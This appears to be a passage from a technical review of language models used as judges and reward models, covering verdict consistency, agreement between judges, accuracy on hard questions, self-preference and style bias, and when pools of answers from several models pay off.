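Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain only a small part of the inconsistency. A reduction of 16.1 per cent would take the average of the 13 judges on SAGE-Hard from 0.41 to about 0.35, still more than twice the average on SAGE-Easy. The rubric may also have helped simply by making the judge reason about the question first. More reasoning made another judge, gpt-oss-120b, more consistent.

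Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't help every judge. Without an explanation, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency on SAGE-Hard rose from 0.413 to 0.649, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349.

Combining judges helped less on SAGE-Hard, where the answers are close in quality, than on SAGE-Easy. A panel of three weaker models was 13 per cent less inconsistent than its best member on SAGE-Easy, but only 4 per cent less on SAGE-Hard. For a panel of three stronger models, the improvements were 7 and 2 per cent. Having several copies of one model debate before deciding usually made the verdicts less consistent.

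### Consistency and accuracy

A judge's inconsistency sets a minimum for its error rate, even though SAGE doesn't measure whether judges rank its answers correctly. If a judge's verdict on a pair changes when the order of the answers is swapped, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 25 per cent of pairs in SAGE-Hard, so at least 12.5 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because this minimum leaves out pairs where the judge made the same mistake in both orders.

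The more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. For 599 of the questions, Feng and colleagues could compare each judge's consistency with its error rate on the source benchmark. The rank correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.89. The correlation is useful for choosing among judges, but it doesn't show that a given judge is more accurate on whichever pool it ranks more consistently. A strong reaction to style can also make a judge's verdicts consistent.

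Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 questions sampled from each set. The students' inconsistency was 0.145 on SAGE-Easy and 0.332 on SAGE-Hard, which the researchers take as a sign that human judgments are an unreliable standard. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. A conflict could therefore mean that two students disagreed, rather than that either was inconsistent.

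Ten of the 13 models contradicted themselves on SAGE-Hard more often than two people contradicted each other, even though being consistent with oneself should be easier than agreeing with someone else. The people saw only a sample of the questions.

### Agreement between different judges

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are ranking. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score answers by 32 models to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The judges ran at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and scored the same answers at each, so the experiment doesn't show how a generator's temperature affects agreement.

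The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically. At a judge temperature of 0, the rank correlations between their average scores for the models were 0.98 to 0.99. They agreed less about individual answers, where the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.72 across all temperatures. A stricter measure, which also penalises one judge for scoring consistently higher than another, averaged 0.67.

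Averaging can explain this difference, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. The 32 models' average scores ranged from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10, with an SD of about 1.6 points. Suppose each judge's score for a single answer has an independent error with an SD of 1.5 points. Averaging over 100 tasks reduces that SD to 0.15 points, which is small enough for two judges' averages to correlate at about 0.99. Judges can therefore agree almost perfectly on models while making large errors on individual answers.

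Song and colleagues calculated the 0.72 figure separately for each model, across answers to different tasks, so it doesn't measure agreement within a candidate pool either. It partly reflects agreement about which tasks the model handled well. The 32 answers to each task form a mixed pool, but the paper doesn't report how well the judges agreed on the order of those answers.

Judges agreed less about answers from higher-scoring models. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between average score and agreement was −0.51. Agreement averaged 0.81 for models without instruction training and 0.76 for models trained to reason step by step. It was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model.

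Song and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on surface features when answers are good. Range restriction is another possible explanation, because a strong model's answers may differ less in quality from one task to the next. The results for the lowest-scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, fit range restriction better. Its average score was 1.22 on a scale that starts at 1, which leaves little room for variation, and the judges agreed least on its answers, at 0.60. Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to incoherent answers that the judges penalised in different ways.

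In a further experiment on answers from two strong models, Song and colleagues had each judge set out what it knew about the subject, consider its likely biases and write its own rubric. The correlation between judges was only about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity). Much of the agreement between judges can therefore come from giving them the same headings. But judges with different rubrics may be measuring different things, and without human ratings the experiment can't show which scores were more accurate.

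In one case, judges did agree on a high score despite a serious fault in the answer, an investment pitch for an education company in China. Using the standard rubric, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation but missed that it did not account for a 2021 policy banning for-profit tutoring in school subjects. After the judges had written out background knowledge and their own rubrics, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

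## How well judges separate right answers from wrong ones

Questions with an answer key test judges more directly than measures of consistency or agreement do, because researchers can check whether the judge ranked the correct answers first. Judges do this well on questions the generator usually gets right, but poorly on questions it rarely gets right. They also miss more errors in answers from a strong model.

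### Accuracy falls when correct answers are rare

In the largest experiment of this kind, Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer multiple-choice questions from four test sets. The model answered each question at least 16 times at a temperature of 1. If these attempts didn't include at least two correct and six wrong answers, it continued up to 64 attempts, or up to 128 if none was correct.

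The researchers then drew five pools of eight answers for each question, and the same model ranked each pool in a separate call. It received the reasoning behind the eight answers in random order, but not the chosen options or which answers were correct. The analysis covers 15,336 questions and 823,988 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

Rank AUC rose steeply with the share of correct answers among all the attempts at a question. Where correct answers were rarest, it was below 0.5, so the judge put the wrong answer first more often than not. Ji and colleagues summarised the relationship with a curve, which can be written as:

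rank AUC = 0.5 + A × o^β ÷ (o^β + m^β)

Here, o is the odds of a correct answer (the share correct divided by the share wrong), A is the curve's full rise above chance, and β sets its steepness. The curve reaches half this rise when o equals m, which happened when 14.7 per cent of attempts were correct.

That percentage isn't a general threshold, because the halfway point differs between question sets. MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, supplied 78 per cent of the pairs and had a halfway point of 13.8 per cent. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 29.8 per cent. In a separate analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, a still harder set, it was 28.6 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 36.9 per cent for open-answer ones.

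The result below 0.5 should also be interpreted cautiously, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the key, even if its reasoning was faulty. The model was prompted to consider a different option on each attempt, so it may have matched the key by luck on questions it couldn't solve. A judge that ranks a well-argued wrong answer above a lucky guess may be assessing the reasoning sensibly, even though the ranking is incorrect.

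### Hard questions produce convincing wrong answers

Pools for easy questions contain more correct answers, so the judge might favour whatever conclusion most answers reach. To test whether this explained the earlier result, Ji and colleagues showed the judge one pool for each of 12,184 questions, always with two correct and six wrong answers. Rank AUC still rose with how often the generator got the question right, in much the same way as before, with a halfway point of 12.2 per cent.

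The cause must therefore lie in the questions and answers. When a generator rarely gets a question right, its wrong answers tend to look as good as its correct ones. In the apixaban example, a judge that accepts the argument from normal kidney function will rank the 5 mg answers highly no matter how many it sees. The pattern also appeared when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's answers, so it doesn't depend on a model judging its own work.

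In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then accept or reject one another's solutions. As problems got harder, the judges rejected more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, with ties counted as half right, rank AUC is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one therefore lowers rank AUC.

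The judges often rejected correct solutions because they couldn't solve the problem themselves. They tended to work out their own answer and compare the solution with it. In the hard problems, 39.1 per cent of the explanations for wrongly rejecting a solution contained a mistake in the judge's own working.

Ji and colleagues also found signs that judges rely on their own assessment of the answer. In 713 pools where correct answers were in the minority, the judge's rank AUC was 0.684 when it was given the answers and the reasoning, and still 0.654 when it was given only the answers.

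Trained reward models have the same difficulty. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) reports that on harder questions, the generator produces fewer correct answers and the reward model is worse at distinguishing them from wrong ones. Both effects make best-of-N selection less accurate.

### The same average accuracy can hide different patterns

Changing the generator can change the relationship between answer diversity and the judge's ability to rank answers without changing the judge's average accuracy. Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek rank two sets of answers from Mimo v2.5, one written with its internal reasoning off and the other with reasoning set to medium. Across 12,477 questions, the mean rank AUC was 0.8493 for both sets.

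When Mimo reasoned, DeepSeek's accuracy again depended strongly on how common correct answers were. The fitted curve had a halfway point of 19.0 per cent and explained about 93 per cent of the variation in rank AUC between groups of questions. When Mimo did not reason, the curve was almost flat and explained about 2 per cent of the variation.

One possible explanation is that without reasoning, Mimo got many questions wrong that DeepSeek could solve, so correct answers were rare but the wrong ones weren't convincing. The share of correct answers also varied less between questions, which left less of a pattern for the curve to fit. On MMLU-Pro, it fell into only 20 of 50 equal bands without reasoning, compared with 49 with reasoning.

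A judge that scores well on average on one generator's answers may not do as well on another generator's hardest questions.

### Combining the judge's ranking with a vote

When a generator samples several answers to a multiple-choice question, the simplest way to choose is to take the most common one. This fails when most of the answers share the same mistake. Ji and colleagues tested whether the judge's ranking could correct such failures. They used 81,390 stored pools of eight answers each, covering 16,278 questions, and changed only the rule for choosing the final answer.

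Their combined rule gives each answer a weight based on its rank, then adds up the weights for each option. One version uses the squares of the numbers from 8 down to 1, so the top answer gets 64, the next 49, and the last 1.

Suppose the judge ranks the three correct answers second, third and fourth, and the other five all give the same wrong option. A simple vote picks the wrong option by five to three, and the judge's first choice is also wrong. With the squared weights, the correct option wins 110 (49 + 36 + 25) to 94 (64 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1).

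| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer chosen at random | 42.53% |
| Most common answer | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Vote weighted by rank, using powers from 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95% |

The benefit of using the judge's first choice instead of the simple vote depended on how common correct answers were. Where fewer than 12.5 per cent of the generator's attempts were correct, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.0 percentage points. The judge ranks answers to such questions poorly, but the vote nearly always fails on them, so even a poor judge can do better. The advantage was 7.9 points where between 12.5 and 62.5 per cent of attempts were correct. Above that range, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote.

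Larger pools also reduced the judge's advantage over the vote. With two answers, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 13.5 points, because a vote between two different answers is a random choice. With 16 answers, there was no clear difference.

Other judges don't always do better than a majority vote. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), two reward models built for mathematics chose among solutions from small Qwen3 models, and their choices were often less accurate than the most common answer.

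### Strong models' errors are harder to catch

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model made the mistakes. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 per cent of those written by Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't due to the weaker model's mistakes coming from easier problems. If the judge accepted 95 per cent of both models' correct solutions, its rank AUC would be 0.82 on the weaker model's solutions and 0.56 on the stronger model's.

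Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may have widened this gap. But in all three subject areas, nearly all the judges caught fewer errors as the generators became stronger.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues used a separate model to look for surface errors in the solutions and found fewer in those from stronger generators. Fluent reasoning can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), every judge accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest generator in the test.

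Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, kept the questions and correct answers the same and changed only the model that wrote the wrong answers. GPT-4o had written a correct explanation for each question and a version with a deliberate error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new flawed versions for 200 questions from the same instructions. All seven judges became less accurate on every type of error, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The largest drops, up to 40 points, were on invented facts.

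GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle, so a model's rating of an error's subtlety can be a poor guide to how hard it is to spot. But changing the writer also meant that judges compared a correct answer from GPT-4o with a flawed one from Claude, instead of two answers from the same model, so some of the drop may come from judges preferring Claude's style. The errors were also deliberate, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find.

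Results for computer code follow the same pattern. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a working program with a faulty one from the same model. When 12 judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5 per cent accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3 per cent on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1 per cent on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model contributed pairs only for problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a stronger model's pairs tend to come from harder problems. This probably accounts for part of the difference.

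### Judges from the generator's own family

A judge may also miss errors that it would have made itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The researchers measured the benefit of judging as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

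Suppose a generator is right 60 per cent of the time and a judge accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 40 per cent of the wrong ones, 77 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

Models generally gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions from other model families. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's, as measured by embeddings. Training models to reason made them better judges of other families' solutions but reduced the gain from judging their own. The advantage of pairing a judge with a different family was clearest for strong models.

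Part of that advantage may come from how strong the generators were. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best at solving the problems, so the other families they judged included many weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch. A fair test would compare judges from different families on the same strong generator's errors.

Judges from other developers aren't fully independent either, since accurate models tend to make the same errors, even across companies. But when Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct, this inflated weaker models' scores most if they came from the same company or had the same architecture as that model.

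Asking the same judge repeatedly may not catch these shared errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the chance of accepting a wrong answer as varying from answer to answer. Suppose a judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers. If the checks were independent, only 0.8 per cent of wrong answers would pass three checks. But if the judge accepts the same 20 per cent every time, all of those answers will pass no matter how many checks the developer adds.

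Models do have some ability to judge their own work, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. On most problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes.

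### What weak models' answers add to a pool

A weak model's wrong answers, like gibberish, can raise a judge's measured accuracy without improving the answer it chooses. Suppose a strong model gives one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the judge has a 60 per cent chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one. A developer then adds four wrong answers from a weak model, and the judge has a 90 per cent chance of ranking the correct answer above each of them.

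| | Strong model's four answers | With four weak answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Rank AUC | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Chance that the judge picks the correct answer | 35% | 33% |
| Recovery | 13% | 24% |

These figures assume normally distributed errors. More than half the pairs are now easy, but the correct answer still has to score higher than the same three convincing wrong answers, plus four new ones. If the judge scores each answer independently, adding wrong answers can never make it more likely to pick the correct one.

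The two Mimo settings show a similar contrast in real data. With pools of 16 answers to the same 11,241 questions, DeepSeek's first choice was right 37.4 percentage points more often than a vote when Mimo didn't reason, and only 3.0 points more often when it did. The larger gain makes the judge seem far more useful in the first setting, even though its choices were right less often there (57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent).

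Judging can still make a cheap generator competitive with an expensive one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions from two sizes of Gemma 2 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The 9B model was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the 27B model before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. This helps a developer who wants to replace an expensive generator, but it doesn't show that adding the smaller model's answers to the larger one's would improve the result.

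If only the weak model gets a question right, the judge has to rank its correct answer above the strong model's convincing error. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges are less accurate on this kind of pair. An average over all pairs can hide poor results on these, so a developer testing a mixed pool should measure rank AUC separately for each generator's wrong answers.

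## When differences in style and source mislead the judge

When a pool mixes answers from different models, a judge's reaction to length, layout or phrasing counts as error, unless the models whose style it favours also tend to be right more often. The harm depends on whether the reaction varies from question to question or always favours the same model.

### Random style errors and constant bonuses

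Suppose models A, B and C answer many questions, and their answers are always worth 8, 7.5 and 7 points. The effect of style on the judge's scores may vary by question, favouring A's paragraphs on one and C's lists on the next. If style shifts each answer's score with an SD of 1 point, the judge ranks A above C on about 76 per cent of questions. Over 100 questions the shifts mostly cancel, and the models' average scores are almost certainly in the right order.

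A judge can also favour the same source every time. Suppose it adds 1.2 points to anything model C writes:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Judge's score | 8 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

The judge now ranks the answers C, A, B on every question, so it gets two of the three pairs wrong and always puts the worst answer first. Repeating the judgment, swapping the order of the answers or adding more questions won't reveal the problem, because the bonus never changes. The bonus does no harm where the gaps in quality exceed 1.2 points.

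### Recognising a model by its writing

A judge can favour a source consistently only if that source's answers have something in common, and research shows that they do. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified, with 97.1 per cent accuracy, which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy on four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so models from one family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy stayed high when the prompts controlled the length and format of the answers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found that models given the same instruction use distinct vocabularies.

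A judge may react to familiar writing without identifying who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues repeated their test on 200 of the physicians' questions, this time showing the model's name beside each answer. The judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Most of the preference therefore comes from the text, so hiding the names offers little protection against it.

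### Separating self-preference from quality

Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can't show bias, since those answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them best overall. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare different judges' rankings of the same answer, subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven other judges.

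Judges' preference for their own answers averaged 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Opus's preference of 0.97 was below average but close to the highest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average and Opus ranked them first almost every time.

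The same approach works for families of models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. Within the Qwen judge's verdicts, Qwen answers did 16 percentage points better than the others, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi answers. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing judges on the same answers gave a different result:

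| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Both families' judges favoured their relatives by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from related models. On average, the judges assigned each token of those answers about twice the probability that they assigned to a token of an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this difference, the estimated family preference fell by 61 per cent. That doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference, because models from one family may produce similar opinions as well as similar phrasing.

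### Self-preference or a shared mistake?

A judge that wrongly treats 5 mg as the right dose will favour any 5 mg answer, whether it or another model wrote it, so its mistake is about medicine rather than authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They count as self-preference only how much more the judge favours its own wrong answer than the other model's.

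On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4 per cent chance of winning, and other models' wrong answers a 42.1 per cent chance. The difference is a real self-preference of 23.3 percentage points, though it rests on only 58 questions. Llama 3.2 3B favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, which reproduced four earlier studies, controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference originally measured. Larger models tended to have more self-preference remaining after this control.

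Ansari and colleagues' measure doesn't include this control. If GPT-5.6 Sol has unusual views about treatment, its answers will reflect them, and it will favor answers that share them, whoever wrote those answers. Those views could be right and the other judges wrong. The physicians' review of the answers was unfinished, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.22 positions is error. If a judge's error comes from a mistaken belief about the dose, rewriting an answer's style won't correct it.

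*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges rate selections made by models, including their own. After allowing for quality, it found no significant self-preference on average, although the judges varied considerably. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge rated those selections highly too.

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where a developer uses one model to write training data and a related model as the judge. The two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other, or both may belong to the same family. In each case, the judges favoured the models trained on that data. A mixed pool can therefore include an answer from a model trained on data from the judge or a related model, even if every answer comes from a different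 company's model.

### Mathematics answers written by people and models

Differences in style can strongly affect measured accuracy. The mathematics section of RewardBench, an older test set for reward models, paired a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by GPT-4. The human solutions were usually shorter and less detailed, so a reward model could pick the right one without checking the mathematics.

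Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built a replacement called RewardMATH. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 has rewritten, and nine incorrect ones written by models. The judge must rank the correct one first. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, set the results from both tests side by side:

| Judge | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
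|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| InternLM2 20B reward model | 95.1% | 34.0% |
| InternLM2 7B reward model | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| AceMath 72B reward model | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from having nine wrong answers instead of one. If errors are normally distributed, a judge that gets 95 per cent of pairs right should pick the correct answer from ten about 77 per cent of the time. The two InternLM2 models did far worse, so they were much weaker judges than their scores on the easier test suggested. Under the same assumption, a score of 30 per cent on ten answers corresponds to only about 73 per cent on pairs.

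GPT-4o's score fell mostly because judging ten answers is harder than judging two. A judge with GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs would be expected to score about 29 per cent on ten answers, and GPT-4o scored 26 per cent. It had also gained much less from the human style than the trained reward models had. The AceMath reward model learned from solutions by 14 different models, which may have made it less dependent on any one style, but it was also larger than most of the others and specialised in mathematics.

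Kim and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on the new test, RewardMATH, correlated strongly with the performance of models trained using that reward model, while its score on RewardBench showed almost no correlation.

### RM-Bench

In many early tests, a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker one wrote the rejected answer, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed this cue from most pairs by using GPT-4o to write both answers. For chat questions, they had it insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong.

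GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in plainer styles, so each had three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. The styles match in three pairs, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted in another three, and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the last three.

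Skywork-Reward 8B had the highest average accuracy of nearly 40 reward models. It was right on 89.0 per cent of pairs when style favoured the right answer, 74.7 per cent when the styles matched, and 46.6 per cent when style favoured the wrong answer. On the last kind of pair, style influenced its scores about as much as correctness did. It did even worse on such pairs in mathematics (28.4 per cent) and code (30.7 per cent).

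A judge can also favour plainer answers, as SOLAR 10.7B did. It was right on 57.5 per cent of pairs when the right answer had the more elaborate style and 69.4 per cent when the wrong answer did. Adding long, formatted answers to a pool could therefore help one judge and mislead another.

### How newer judges react to style

Style still affects newer judges, but the measured size of the effect varies widely. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even Skywork-Reward-V2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three judges preferred longer answers, while a fourth, a Skywork judge, showed no such preference.

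In the study of physicians' questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. This association is not all error, since longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the judging criteria. Norman and colleagues measured length bias on a scale with a maximum of 1, and all 21 judges scored below 0.011.

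Test sets may hide a judge's reaction to length. If length or layout predicts the right answer in a test set, a judge that relies on it looks accurate. Chen and colleagues trained simple models to predict the labels in five public test sets from surface features alone, and the models matched 55 to 67 per cent of the labels.

### Matching and rewriting styles

The most direct remedy is to make the answers similar in style. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward 8B was 28.1 points more accurate on style-matched pairs than on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, but 14.3 points less accurate than on pairs where style favoured the right one. Matching styles should therefore help less in a pool where the better models also write in the style the judge favours.

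Matching answers on one feature can also create a new cue. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers in part of its test so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer answer. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance by always choosing it.

A developer could have a model rewrite every answer in one style, rank the rewrites and then return the original version of the winner. But the rewriting model might correct an error or leave out the sentence that contains it. Even harmless changes can affect scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that small changes to the input sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions.

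Paraphrasing may also correct for a bias that the judge doesn't have. Roytburg and colleagues reran an earlier study that had tested paraphrasing as a remedy for self-preference. On that study's reading questions, two of the three judges showed no self-preference after controlling for shared mistakes.

### Adjusting for style statistically

An evaluator comparing models can leave the answers alone and estimate how much style affects the verdicts. A simple version adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

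log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + β × (log₂ of i's length − log₂ of j's length)

Here, β is the advantage, in log-odds, from doubling an answer's length. Suppose model A beats model B 60 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are twice as long. If β is 0.5, A's predicted win rate at equal length is only 48 per cent.

Controlling for answer length can change win rates substantially. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, it raised the win rate of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 22.1 to 35.3 per cent and lowered that of a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on a reward model's preferences from 44.8 to 41.5 per cent. This reduced the Qwen model's lead over GPT-4 from about 23 points to 6.

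The adjustment treats length as irrelevant to quality, which penalises a model whose longer answers contain more useful information. It also corrects only for features the evaluator measures. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, general similarity of style and several other factors, the estimated family preference didn't fall. Adding human judgments of quality as a control didn't reduce it either.

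### Using unrelated judges

A judge from a family that wrote none of the answers has no related model's answers to favour, unless one of the generators was trained on its outputs. When the pool includes answers from every major family, a developer can instead use a panel with one judge from each. Each source then gets a bonus from one judge. These bonuses cancel only if they are equal, and in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues the largest was more than twice the smallest.

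Changing the membership of the judging panel altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced by model family. These judges were also unreliable in other ways, reversing 55.4 per cent of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, so the effect on a stronger panel could differ.

A panel also keeps any bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that the judges' ratings of how verbose models' responses were had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

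### Training judges on the differences that matter

Reward models learn their style preferences partly from the preference data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work showing that the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open datasets, and that training amplifies this imbalance. They tried to correct it without collecting new data. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on the different kinds of RM-Bench pair. They then retrained the model with weights intended to improve results on pairs where style favours the wrong answer, in exchange for worse results on pairs where style favours the right one.

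| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Style favours right answer | Styles match | Style favours wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted by subject as well | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The first set of weights made the model less sensitive to style but no better at recognising correct answers. That would help when the wrong answers in a pool are more polished, but hurt when the correct answers are more polished. The finer weights raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points. The RM-Bench gains may also be overstated, because the method used that benchmark to choose the weights.

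*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to identify which differences between two answers should count. The judge first lists the differences and labels each as material or immaterial. A wrong dose, for example, is material, while length and formatting are immaterial unless the question specifies them. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, checks both answers against it and gives a verdict.

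A larger model produces the training examples. It writes each rubric after seeing the question and the list of differences, but not the answers, which makes it harder to invent criteria that justify preferring the longer answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge only when its verdict is right, and the reward is proportional to the number of reference differences it found.

Rewarding only correct verdicts raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2 to 85.4 per cent but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent. The share of verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons rose from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. With the full reward, accuracy was 86.1 per cent on RewardBench and 76.1 per cent on RM-Bench, and that share fell to 5.1 per cent.

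RightDiff's RM-Bench score beat GPT-4o's 72.5 per cent, but the commercial judges in the comparison date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how RightDiff compares with the strongest current models. The score is also an average over all three kinds of pair, which can hide a remaining preference for style. Models wrote the reference differences and checked whether the judge had found them, so the judge would get no credit for finding a difference that those models overlooked.

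## When a varied pool helps a judge pick a better answer

A judge can rank a mixed pool accurately and still pick a worse answer than a single strong model would have given. Adding weaker models' answers makes many pairs easy to rank, but it also lowers the pool's average quality. The developer gains only if the judge's choice more than makes up for that loss.

### The break-even point

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, work out how good a judge must be for a mixed pool to pay off. Let M be the average quality of the pool's answers and O the expected quality of its best answer. Selector quality, s, is the share of the gap between M and O that the judge's choice captures, so it is the same quantity as recovery. On average, the judge's pick is worth:

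M + s × (O − M)

The alternative is a single answer from a strong model whose average quality is μ, where μ lies between M and O. The mixed pool does better when M + s × (O − M) is greater than μ. Subtracting M from both sides and dividing by O − M gives the threshold that s must exceed:

s* = (μ − M) ÷ (O − M)

Suppose the strong model's answers average 7.0 points, the mixed pool averages 6.5, and the pool's best answer averages 7.8. To match the strong model, the judge must recover 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 38 per cent, of the gap between the pool's average and its best answer. A judge that recovers 21 per cent, like GPT-5 in Landesberg's main experiment, would pick answers averaging about 6.8 points, so the developer would do better to ask the strong model once. A judge that recovers 50 per cent would average 7.15, slightly better than the strong model.

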